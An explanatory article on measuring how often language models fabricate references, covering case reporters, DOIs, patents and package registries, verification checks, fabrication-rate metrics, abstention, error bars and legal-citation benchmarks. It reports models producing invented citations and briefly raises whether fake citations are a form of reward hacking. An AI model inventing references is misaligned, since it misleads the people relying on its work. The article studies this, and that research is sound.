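# Measuring fabricated references with case reporters, DOIs, patents and package registries

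## What is a fabricated reference, and what can a registry settle?

A fabricated reference is a citation, produced by a language model, to something that does not exist, such as a court decision, paper, patent or software package. Many researchers say "hallucinated" instead. The problem became widely known in 2023, when a US judge sanctioned two New York lawyers over a brief containing fictitious cases from ChatGPT. Fabricated references have since turned up in scientific papers and government reports.

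Most false statements from a language model take work to expose, because someone has to pin down what the sentence claims, find evidence and judge whether the evidence fits. A reference to a case, paper, patent or package is easier to check, because some institution keeps a list of the ones that exist. This list is called a registry, and the string or number under which it files an item is the item's identifier. Looking up the identifier replaces some or all of the judgement. How much it replaces depends on what is being checked, and people who count "fake citations" do not all check for the same thing.

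### Citing from memory

Training a language model consists mostly of having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The model writes by repeating that prediction one token at a time. In a closed-book setting, with no search tool attached, it does this without access to a list of papers or cases. It has only the patterns it absorbed from its training text, such as what titles in a field sound like, which surnames go with which topics, and that a volume number follows the name of a journal. A famous paper's full reference has occurred so often in that text that the likeliest continuation is also the true one, but for an obscure paper the likeliest continuation may be a blend of references to similar papers.

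A fabricated reference can mix real details with invented ones. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a nonexistent article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", dated 2010, with four authors, a journal, a volume, an issue and a page range. The journal was real, and Niimi traced two of the surnames to one genuine paper and the opening words of the title to another. The rest of the title and the numbers were invented.

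In the main experiment, Niimi collected 100 references from the same model, five on each of twenty computer-science topics. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing, even though the prompt had told the model to leave any field blank if it was unsure. Among the references to real papers, those with higher citation counts matched the true records more closely (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the count), and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced records almost word for word. This fits the account above, though the sample is small and a citation count is only a stand-in for how often a record occurs in the training text.

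A correctly formatted reference is not evidence that its contents are correct. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models write 108,000 references in eight citation styles, from APA to IEEE, and checked each field separately. Changing the style moved the error rate of any field by less than four percentage points, but error rates differed greatly between fields. When the researchers requested fifteen references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the strongest of the nine, got 40% of the titles right and only 13% of the author lists. A model can fill every field of a reference plausibly with details that belong to different works, or to none.

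### Four kinds of registry

Publishers collect the opinions of American courts in numbered volumes called case reporters. A citation gives the volume, the reporter's abbreviated name and the page on which the opinion starts. For instance, 372 U.S. 335, the example in Clearinghouse's *Citations*, refers to volume 372 of the *United States Reports*, page 335. No single body maintains the whole set. A private company, West, publishes the *Federal Reporter*, which covers the federal appeals courts and whose second series, F.2d, ends at volume 999. Reporters don't include every opinion, and trial-court opinions generally go unpublished, according to the University of Richmond School of Law's *Federal Case Law* guide.

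In practice, people check a citation against a database built on these books, either a subscription service such as Westlaw or the free CourtListener, which the nonprofit Free Law Project runs. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* searches about 18.1 million citations. It returns different codes for a citation it finds, a well-formed citation it cannot find, a citation to a reporter that does not exist (such as "33 Umbrella 422"), and an ambiguous citation (such as "1 H. 150", which could refer to reporters from Ohio, Hawaii or New York). Free Law Project estimates that, as of 2023, CourtListener held more than 99.9% of the country's published precedential case law. Very recent decisions are harder to check this way because a decision has no volume or page to cite until it appears in a book (Palin, 2026, *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*). About 20 states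 avoid this problem by having courts issue their own "neutral" citations.

*DOIs.* A digital object identifier (DOI) is a permanent label for a paper, dataset or other object. For example, the DOI system's handbook has the DOI 10.1000/182. The DOI Foundation's *DOI Prefix* explains that the part before the slash, the prefix, consists of a directory indicator, usually 10, and a code for the registrant, here 1000. The part after the slash is the suffix. The registrant, typically a publisher, can choose any suffix not already used under that prefix. The DOI Foundation governs the system, and agencies register the DOIs. Crossref is the main agency for scholarly publishing. A DOI becomes active only when the publisher registers it with the agency. From then on, a web service called the resolver redirects anyone who enters the DOI to the object's current location. The DOI Foundation's *Key Facts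 on Digital Object Identifier System* puts the total at approximately 275 million DOIs under more than 155,000 prefixes.

The foundation and its agencies promise that a registered DOI will keep working, but many real papers and books have no DOI. Crossref's *Constructing your DOIs* advises publishers to pick random suffixes that carry no readable information, partly to discourage people from predicting them. Where a publisher follows that advice, nobody can work out a paper's DOI from its title and authors, so a model citing from memory has either memorised the DOI or is guessing.

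A patent exists because an office granted it, so that office's register is about as complete as a registry gets. The United States Patent and Trademark Office keeps the American register. In US 10,000,000 B2, "US" is the country, the number is the patent's place in a series that began in 1836, and the kind code "B2" marks a granted patent whose application the office had already published. The European Patent Office gathers records from offices around the world in Espacenet, a free database.

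*Package registries.* Programmers often install packages of code that others have published. Python packages are mainly on PyPI, the Python Package Index, which the Python Software Foundation maintains. JavaScript packages are on npm, which GitHub owns. The identifier is a name, such as `requests` on PyPI. On npm the name can include a scope, as in `@babel/core`, where `@babel` identifies the user or organisation that publishes the package and `core` identifies the package. An install command sends the name to the registry and downloads whatever the registry holds under it. Both registries list what their users upload, without guaranteeing its quality. Anyone with an account can claim an unused name, so a package name that a model invented may belong to a real package a week later.

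### Three checks on one citation

An existence check tests whether the identifier or title is in the registry. An identity check tests whether the registered item is the one the reference describes, with the same title, parties or authors. A support check tests whether the item supports the claim the writer cites it for.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) give an example from their tests of ChatGPT models on legal drafting: "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The citation looks correct because the reporter and volume are real and the range 352–53 points to specific pages of the opinion.

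The first check is whether the cited reference exists. Liu and colleagues treat 995 F.2d 348 as a citation that exists because page 348 of that volume has a court opinion on it. But a case citation gives the page on which the opinion starts, and a decision on the New York Courts website cites this opinion as 995 F.2d 346 and quotes from page 354. Page 348 is therefore in the middle of the opinion. A person who opens the volume to that page will find a case, but searching for the citation in a database that indexes opinions only by their first page will return nothing.

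The citation fails the identity check because the opinion on that page is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co., not the case named. The court and year are correct for Malcolm, which the Second Circuit decided in 1993. Searching for the name alone would not have exposed the mismatch, since many real decisions are titled "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas".

The citation also fails on support, because pages 352–53 of Malcolm discuss asbestos plaintiffs, not the law on grand juries. The case is about when a court may try asbestos claims together, and New York Courts decisions cite it for the factors a judge should weigh.

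Here the identity check was enough, but in other cases only the support check reveals the fault. Liu and colleagues describe a motion that cited Blackwell v. Eskin, 916 A.2d 1123, for a point about defamation that the opinion does not contain. The case is a real Pennsylvania decision and the motion gave its correct name and number, so finding the error requires reading the opinion as well as checking a registry.

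Liu and colleagues sort the faults they saw in court filings into five types. A non-existent citation fails the existence check, and a mismatched case name fails the identity check. A wrong page within the right case, an altered quotation, and a misstatement of what the court held all fail the support check. The researchers planted such faults in legal briefs and tested whether AI systems with search tools could find them. The best system reliably found non-existent citations and mismatched case names. It caught 84% of the misstated holdings but only 18% of the wrong page numbers. Part of the difficulty was that page-level text is often available only by subscription.

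Liu and colleagues test both existence and identity, counting a citation as fabricated if it matches no real case or if the name does not go with the number. By this rule the Grand Jury citation is a fabrication. They call their count a conservative lower bound because it does not test support. An identity check can establish little about a package name that is in the registry, because a bare name comes with no author or title to compare.

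### Error, learned falsehood and deceit

A reference that matches nothing in a database is not necessarily fabricated. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched the main bibliographic databases for 111 million references from scientific papers. They found that a small and fairly steady share had no match even before ChatGPT appeared. On inspection, these were mostly formatting problems and works that the databases do not index.

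Readers can usually still find the real item when a reference contains an ordinary slip, and researchers use this to separate errors from fabrications. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) told their human annotators to accept a title if it was close enough to a real one to pass for human error. A title that dropped the word "an" from "an insightful parody" counted as real, but one that dropped the whole subtitle counted as invented. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and it is harder to set when the check covers more than titles. Niimi's partly wrong references include a genuine machine-learning paper that the model cited with made-up co-authors, the wrong venue and false page numbers. Because the paper exists, the reference is not a fabricated one, even though most of its details are made up.

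A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training data. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish groundedness, whether a statement has a basis in the training data, from correctness, whether it is true. Their example is the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, which is false but which a model may repeat because it appeared in the training data. They reserve "hallucination" for text with little or no basis in that data. The distinction affects the remedy, because cleaner training data should reduce learned errors but may not reduce invented ones. A registry lookup cannot distinguish the two, because if enough real bibliographies cite a non-existent paper, a model may reproduce the reference faithfully, and the lookup will fail just as it would for a newly invented one.

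Deceit requires someone who knows that the reference is false. People have invented precedents, and Liu and colleagues point to a made-up citation in a federal case from 2009. But a lookup can't identify deceit, because it gives the same result for a forger's citation, a model's guess and the filing of a lawyer who trusted the guess. Agrawal and colleagues asked models repeatedly who wrote a given title and checked whether the answers agreed. They found evidence that models often have some internal sign that a reference is bad. A sign of uncertainty falls well short of an intention to mislead, however, and they call the word "hallucinate" an anthropomorphism.

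### The fruit fly of false output

Biologists study the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* largely because it is convenient, and they expect much of what they learn to apply to animals that are harder to keep. Agrawal and colleagues proposed using invented references as a similar "model organism" for research on false output from language models. References are easy to label because a paper's title is a fixed string that can be searched for, while a factual claim can be worded in many ways. Titles also probably occur in the training data, since publishers post them widely on the web to help people find their papers. This matters because researchers usually cannot inspect the training data, so they cannot directly test whether a model's output is grounded in it. For titles, a web search is a rough substitute. Agrawal and colleagues add that many researchers already know how to check a reference.

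They drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each model for five existing works on each, which gave 1,000 titles per model. A program searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and labelled it invented if the search returned no results. To check these labels, four computer scientists labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One matched the program's labels on all 100, and the other three matched on 99 each.

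That agreement is excellent and justifies using the automatic label for this task, but it covers only titles in one field from one model. The annotators also worked from Google search links that the researchers had supplied, so the human and automatic labels were not fully independent. Both could have wrongly marked a real work as fabricated if neither search engine had indexed it. The label also tests only whether a title exists, so a real title with the wrong authors would pass.

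Zhao and colleagues make the case for easy labels even more bluntly: "A cited reference exists or it does not." The fruit fly analogy is weaker when it comes to expecting findings to carry over. Fruit flies are useful because they share many biological mechanisms with other animals, and it is an open question how far the mechanisms behind an invented reference are also behind, say, a wrong medical claim. Chen and colleagues report a discouraging result. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whether a given field of a reference was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they had trained on, and between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others. A detector for false author lists was close to useless on false titles in the same set of references. Other methods may generalise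 better, but anyone who wants to extend findings about references to false statements at large has to show case by case that they apply.

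## How is a fabrication rate computed from registry lookups?

Researchers compute a model's fabrication rate by prompting it many times, extracting the references from its answers, looking each one up, and dividing the number of fabrications by some total. Every step involves choices, some of which change the result more than switching models would.

### Prompts and conditions

Models recall famous papers better than obscure or new ones, so the wording of the request strongly affects the fabrication rate. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on about a hundred topics. When the prompt requested the most influential papers, 55.0% of the references had no close match in three databases, compared with 74.1% when it requested recent advances. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, found a steeper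 effect from limiting the publication years, which cut the share of GPT-4o's references that they could confirm from 23.5% to 1.9%.

Naser's prompts also required at least eight papers. A quota should raise the fabrication rate, because a model that can recall only three real papers must invent five to meet it, but the evidence is mixed. When Zhao, Tang and Qian asked for a literature survey with eight references instead of a paragraph with five, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that were confirmed rose from 38.1% to 47.5%, while that of the much weaker Qwen 2.5-14B fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. The survey prompt also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quota's effect.

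Including easy prompts lowers the fabrication rate. Naser's overall rate is 41.7%, lower than the rate for either kind of request, apparently because the total includes prompts in which the model picked papers from a list of real ones. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, 11.4%, but it gave about half as many references as most of the other models, so references from these easy prompts may make up more of its total.

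Basing prompts on cases where references were already fabricated probably raises the measured rate. Liu and colleagues modelled their 92 legal prompts on court filings that contained fabricated citations. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in a missing reference in 69 biomedical passages, 50 of which had been published with a fabricated reference. Such prompts are a reasonable way to study fabrication, but the resulting rate does not estimate how often it happens in everyday use.

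All of these tests were closed-book. A model with a search tool can copy a real record instead of recalling one, which should lower the fabrication rate. But fabrication persists even when the system has access to the corpus, according to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026).

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero the model always picks the likeliest token, which can raise or lower the fabrication rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a true-or-false test where a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from one third to one, for an average score of two thirds. At temperature zero the score rises to three quarters, because the model now always gets right every question it used to get right more than half the time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and recommends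 sampling several answers per question instead.

Taking more samples raises the expected share of fabricated references if researchers count each distinct reference only once, but not if they count every occurrence. Naser ran each prompt three times. References that a model gave in at least two runs matched a real paper 88.9% of the time, against 28.6% for references it gave in only one. Because real references recur more often, removing duplicates discards a larger share of them than of the invented ones.

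### From text to verdict

The next step is to extract the references. For papers, a program splits each entry into title, authors, venue, year and DOI. For software, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected package names from install commands and import statements. Overlooking references can raise or lower the rate, but mistaking other text for a reference nearly always raises it, because that text rarely matches a registry record. For instance, a Python import statement names a module, and the module's name can differ from that of the package containing it. Code that imports `yaml` needs the package PyYAML. When Churilov removed such names and other false positives, every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

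Normalisation then removes differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and punctuation. Removing too little raises the fabrication rate, because a real title with a stray character may find no match, while removing too much lowers it by matching invented items to similar real ones. For court cases, *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tolerates differences in the case name but not in the volume, reporter or page. Under this rule, "466 U.S. 668" matches the full citation of Strickland v. Washington, but "231 Ariz. 150" does not match "231 Ariz. 145".

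Searching more databases can only reduce the number of references without a match. Zhao, Tang and Qian searched two, and Topaz and colleagues searched four. Failed requests need separate treatment. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that scores a reference zero when a busy service drops the request, the same score it gives an invented reference. Churilov guarded against this by checking each package name with two methods, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart, and calling it absent only if all four lookups returned "not found". He still counted a name as fabricated if someone registered it after the model produced it.

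A package name either matches or it doesn't, but a scholarly reference can match partly, so researchers must set a threshold. Zhao, Tang and Qian score each candidate record as

s = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

where *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames, *y* the agreement on the year and *v* the similarity of the venues, each from 0 to 1. They label a reference existing if its best score is at least 0.85, unresolved from 0.60 up to 0.85, and fabricated below that. A reference with the right title, year and venue but entirely wrong authors scores 0.80, which makes it unresolved.

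A stricter threshold can raise the fabrication rate substantially. Naser's main results require a score of 80 out of 100, and 56.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's references count as fabricated. At a threshold of 65, that falls to 22.8%, and GPT-5-nano drops from second place to fifth in the ranking. The lower threshold seems more accurate, because when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, the model judged 71 of them genuine.

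The procedure gives one of three verdicts: exists, absent or unknown. Only 21 of the 2,464 package names that Churilov checked against the live registries were unknown. In Zhao, Tang and Qian's study, 36% to 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. With their basic prompt, 15.7% of Claude Sonnet's references were fabricated and 46.2% were unresolved, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 62%. They checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found 16 fabricated, 4 real and 15 still unresolved. If 16 in 35 of Claude Sonnet's unresolved references were fabricated, its rate would be about 37%, more than double the rate from clear fabrications alone.

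### Two rates that can disagree

Suppose a model gives N responses, and response *i* contains *mᵢ* references, of which *fᵢ* are fabricated. Then:

mention-level rate = (sum of all *fᵢ*) / (sum of all *mᵢ*)

response-level rate = (number of responses with *fᵢ* ≥ 1) / N

A model that gives ten references per response and invents one of them every time has a mention-level rate of 10% and a response-level rate of 100%. A model that gives one reference per response and invents it in three responses out of ten scores 30% on both. The first model therefore looks better than the second on the mention-level rate but worse on the response-level rate.

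The mention-level rate suits a reader deciding how far to trust a particular reference, and the response-level rate suits one who wants to know whether a whole document is free of fabrications. Longer reference lists raise the response-level rate even if the mention-level rate stays the same. If each reference independently had a 5% chance of being fabricated, 23% of responses with five references would contain a fabrication, as would 54% of responses with fifteen. This matters in practice because Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each legal document.

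Churilov reports both rates for five models, each of which answered about 40,000 programming prompts:

| Model | Fabricated, % of package mentions | Responses with a fabrication, % | Refusals, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

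GPT-5.4-mini has the highest fabrication rate per mention and the lowest per response. Its rate per mention is not significantly different from those of Gemini and DeepSeek, and its rate per response is not significantly different from Claude Haiku's. Compared with Claude Sonnet, however, it is significantly worse per mention and significantly better per response.

The main reason is that GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly a third of the prompts. A refusal names no packages, so it doesn't change the mention-level rate, but it counts as a response without a fabrication, which lowers the response-level rate. When only answered prompts are counted, GPT-5.4-mini's response-level rate is 3.1%, the third highest of the five. The rest of the difference comes from how many packages the models name per answered prompt. Churilov's counts imply about 0.7 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.9 for Gemini and 1.1 for Claude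 Sonnet.

### Why abstention belongs beside the rate

A model that refuses every request has a response-level fabrication rate of zero, so a table that lists only fabrication rates would wrongly rank it as the best model.

Topaz and colleagues found a less extreme case. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of their 26 models, fabricating references in 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%. Whether Opus did better than Sonnet depends on whether a refusal counts as a success. It probably does for a user who would paste the reference into a manuscript unchecked, but a user who checks everything may prefer more attempts.

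Dropping the refusals leaves the models scored on different questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable. If Opus declined the hardest passages, its 21.3% comes from an easier set than Sonnet's 13.0%.

Abstention can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Chen, Yin and Zhou told three models not to guess when unsure of a legal citation. Before the instruction, all of Llama-3.1-8B's failed answers named a specific but wrong authority. Afterwards 62.7% did, and the model abstained 37.3% of the time. This made the model safer to use, but its share of correct answers stayed near zero. A lower fabrication rate can come from either abstention or better recall, and reporting the correct, fabricated and declined shares together shows which.

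### Error bars when references come in groups

If one reference in a response is fabricated, the others are more likely to be fabricated too, because they share a topic and the model's accuracy varies by topic. Five references from one response therefore provide less information than five from separate responses. The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that references are independent, so it gives too narrow a range.

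Correlation between references in the same response increases the variance of the estimated fabrication rate. The increase is given by the survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. The variance is multiplied by 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average number of references per response and ρ is the correlation. Suppose 200 responses contain 1,000 references, of which 5% are fabricated. Treating the references as independent gives a 95% interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%. If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, and the interval widens to about 2.7% to 7.3%, the same precision as about 333 independent references would give.

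Researchers seldom need to estimate ρ, because they can use a cluster bootstrap instead. A program draws whole responses at random with replacement, recomputes the rate, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this. If a model answered the same prompt several times, the program should draw prompts with all their responses, because those responses are related too.

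Adjusting for clustering can widen an interval considerably. Topaz and colleagues classified 24,518 responses, of which 55.4% were fabricated. Treating the responses as independent would give a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. Resampling the 69 passages gave an interval from 50.2% to 60.5%, roughly eight times as wide. Churilov's intervals for the mention-level rates treat every mention as independent, so they are probably too narrow. The gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet would still be significant even if clustering doubled the variance.

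### Correcting for an imperfect checker

Resampling deals with chance, but not with a checker that makes systematic mistakes. Two numbers describe those mistakes. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of fabricated references that the checker flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of real references that it passes. If *p* is the true fabrication rate, the observed rate *q* consists of correct flags and false alarms:

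*q* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *q* = *p*(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 5% of a model's references. The true rate is then (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.93, or about 3.2%. Nearly two in five flags are false alarms, even though the checker is fairly good.

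The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate when both come from validation data:

Var(*p*) = [ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + Se(1 − Se)*p*²/*m* + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)²/*r* ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of references in the main test, *m* the number of known fabrications used to estimate sensitivity, and *r* the number of known real references used to estimate specificity. When fabrication is uncommon, the term with *r* can easily dominate. Suppose that in the example above *n* is 1,000, and *m* and *r* are 100 each. If sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the 95% interval would be 3.2% plus or minus 1.5 points. Because they are estimated from the validation sample, the interval is plus or minus 3.2 points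 and reaches almost to zero. Running more known real references through the checker would narrow it much more than checking another thousand of the model's references.

Many validation studies don't supply the right numbers. The test set in *Hallucination Detector* contains only fabrications, so it yields a sensitivity but no specificity, and a tool that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Naser sampled references by verdict and checked how often each verdict was right, as did Zhao, Tang and Qian. This measure is useful, but it differs from specificity because the share of flags that are right depends on how common fabrication was in the sample.

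The validation references must also resemble those in the main test. A checker validated on well-known journal articles will look more specific than it is on workshop papers. One warning sign is a negative corrected rate, which here would occur if the checker flagged fewer than 2% of references. This can happen by chance, but it can also mean the assumed specificity is wrong for those references.

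### When fabrication is rare

Suppose someone runs the same checker on 100,000 references from published papers, and 100 of the references (0.1%) are fabricated. The checker flags 95 of the fabrications, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the 99,900 real references, or 1,998. About 95% of the 2,093 flags are therefore false alarms, and the observed fabrication rate is 2.1%, about 21 times the true rate.

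The formula would still recover the 0.1% if the researcher knew the exact specificity. But if the true specificity were 98.1% and the researcher assumed 98%, the corrected rate would come out just below zero, because the error of 0.1 percentage points is as large as the rate being measured. For half of its flags to be correct, the checker would need a specificity of about 99.9%. The original checker is adequate for a closed-book test where a model invents 40% of its references, since only about 3% of its flags are wrong.

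Published papers may be even harder to check than this example. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites an audit of biomedical papers that found 4,046 fabrications while verifying about 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. A checker with 98% specificity would raise about 1.9 million false alarms on that many references.

İlter (2026) describes such a failure in an earlier version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, which reported that 17.0% of the citations in recent surveys of language-model research could not be traced. After rebuilding the procedure and reviewing the doubtful cases, İlter found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. The rebuilt program's automatic pass had a specificity of roughly 99.5%, far higher than that of the checker in the example, yet only 5 of the 49 references it flagged as candidate fabrications were fabricated.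 The program had classified the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real papers. İlter found them only because the review covered all 326 flagged and partially matched references.

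## How often do models invent court cases and statutes?

Published rates of legal "hallucination" range from 0% to 88%, but the highest mostly measure wrong answers about real cases, not invented cases. When researchers looked up each citation, they found rates from 0% to 53%, depending mainly on the model.

### The early figures

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study, *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew cases at random from the US district courts, the federal appeals courts and the Supreme Court, and asked four models about them. Some questions were simple, such as which court decided the case, what its citation was, or who wrote the majority opinion. Others asked for the holding (the point of law the court decided) or the case's relationship to another precedent. ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88%. The models did better on newer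 and more prominent cases, as one would expect if they were answering from memory.

In this study, a hallucination is an answer that conflicts with the facts, such as naming the wrong judge or misstating the holding. Each question included a real case, so most of these errors didn't involve an invented one. The question about the case's citation comes closest to testing for fabricated references, because a model that doesn't remember the volume and page may make them up, but it was only one of many tasks.

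The abstract gives the figure as "at least 58%", and the "at least" is justified. Dahl and colleagues checked answers to the simple questions against known facts about the case, but for the complex ones they looked for contradictions between a model's own answers. This method misses errors when the answers are consistent but wrong. Liu and colleagues later reused 300 of the answers about holdings in LePhantomCite, their benchmark for citation checkers. Of these, 115 had originally been labeled free of hallucination. When Liu and colleagues checked all 300 against Westlaw, they could confirm only 42.

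In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a legal database and then have a model write an answer from the documents they find. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. A response counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support what it said. The second fault can occur even when every cited case is real. Retrieval gives the model real cases to cite, but the model can still misread one or attach it to the wrong claim. The 17% to 33% range is therefore not an estimate of how often the tools cite cases that do not exist.

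### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues measured fabrication more directly. They collected court filings that contained fabricated citations and wrote prompts that could have produced those filings. One prompt is for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay court fees. It includes her finances, her arguments and an instruction to cite relevant cases. The model has to choose the cases, as it would for a litigant who had none in mind.

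Liu and colleagues gave 92 such prompts to eight models spanning late 2023 to late 2025: two versions of GPT-3.5, four versions of GPT-4o, plus GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Each had at some point been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so people without a lawyer were likely to use them. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw.

Checking Westlaw as well was important because CourtListener can miss real citations. In a separate collection of federal appeals briefs from 2012 to 2021, which lawyers wrote before ChatGPT existed, about 10% of the distinct citations returned nothing from CourtListener, mostly because they used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. If the models cited cases in a similar way, checking CourtListener alone would have wrongly flagged more citations than the better models fabricated.

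About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best of the mid-2024 GPT-4o releases, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 release of GPT-4o is statistically significant (p = 0.001). These mention-level rates count a citation as fabricated even if its volume and page lead to a real case with a different name.

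The lowest rate, 1.23%, represents only about a dozen fabrications, since eight thousand citations from eight models is about a thousand per model. The rise back to 6.57% is harder to attribute to chance, and it shows that a newer model isn't automatically safer. But the comparison covers only particular releases from one company, on prompts chosen because similar requests had gone wrong before.

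Newer models also cite more cases per document, so their documents take more work to check. If each model wrote one document per prompt, the eight models averaged about eleven citations per document. At GPT-5.1's rate, eleven citations would include an average of 0.7 fabrications, compared with 0.14 at GPT-4o's best rate.

The choice of cases changed too. GPT-3.5 cited mostly landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations from other sources, while the median for GPT-4o fell as low as 105. Citing less famous cases doesn't explain fabrication well, because GPT-4o cited the least famous cases and had the lowest fabrication rate, while GPT-3.5 had the highest rate despite citing the most famous ones.

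A likelier explanation is that GPT-3.5 may have memorized the landmark cases and invented much of the rest. Only real cases have citation counts, so its counts would then come from famous cases. GPT-4o had apparently memorized more of the less famous ones. This doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, and the experiment doesn't test possible causes, such as a change in training or a greater tendency to answer when uncertain.

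### Why a 94% "misleading answer rate" is not a fabrication rate

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen and colleagues tested 21 models, and 20 of them had a "Misleading Answer Rate" above 94%. The exception, GPT-5-mini, had a rate of 89%. This rate does not measure how often models invent the cases they cite from memory.

The researchers sampled 1,000 recent US opinions from Harvard's Caselaw Access Project and had language models turn them into almost 24,000 test questions. In the retrieval task, the model reads a lawyer's question based on an opinion and has to name the cases the opinion cites. One question concerns a passenger in a car that police in New Jersey searched without a warrant. Its answer key lists at least thirteen citations, most of them to New Jersey decisions. The completion task gives the model a few of the citations and asks for the others.

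Both tasks use an F1 score, which is twice the number of matching citations divided by the combined number of citations in the model's list and the answer key. Scores range from 0 for no matches to 100 for identical lists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 6.80 on retrieval and 6.35 on completion.

These scores are very low, though a perfect score was unrealistic. Two good lawyers answering the New Jersey question would probably cite different cases, and each would lose points for every case they cited that the judge hadn't. The researchers also capped answers at 400 tokens, which limits how much of a long list a model can reproduce. Still, a model that recalls case law well should score more than 7.

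The Misleading Answer Rate (MAR) looks only at the failures:

MAR = (responses that score 40 or less and name at least one authority) / (all responses that score 40 or less)

It covers the retrieval and completion tasks, plus a third in which the model has to recognise a case from an anonymised description. A model that failed only ten of a thousand questions, and named a wrong case each time, would have a MAR of 100%.

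A response can also count as misleading without inventing any cases. Suppose an opinion cites thirteen cases and a model names five real ones, three of which the opinion also cites. The F1 score is 2 × 3 / (5 + 13), or 33 out of 100, which is below the threshold.

Nearly every answer on the retrieval and completion tasks fails, so MAR on those tasks is close to the share of responses that name any authority at all. In effect, it measures how seldom a model abstains. In the benchmark's abstention experiment, the MAR and the abstention rate add up to exactly 100% for each of the three models, with or without the extra instruction.

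Chen and colleagues recognise that an unmatched citation need not be fake. They had reviewers examine a sample of the citations that were missing from the answer keys and sort them into four groups:

- authorities that don't exist or that the reviewers couldn't verify
- wrong or malformed citations to real authorities
- real authorities that don't answer the question
- real authorities that may be relevant but that the judge didn't cite

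This is the right audit for the purpose, but it is presented as qualitative, with no counts for the groups, so the MAR can't be converted into a fabrication rate. Searching CourtListener for every citation the models produced would supply most of the missing information and would be easy to add to the benchmark.

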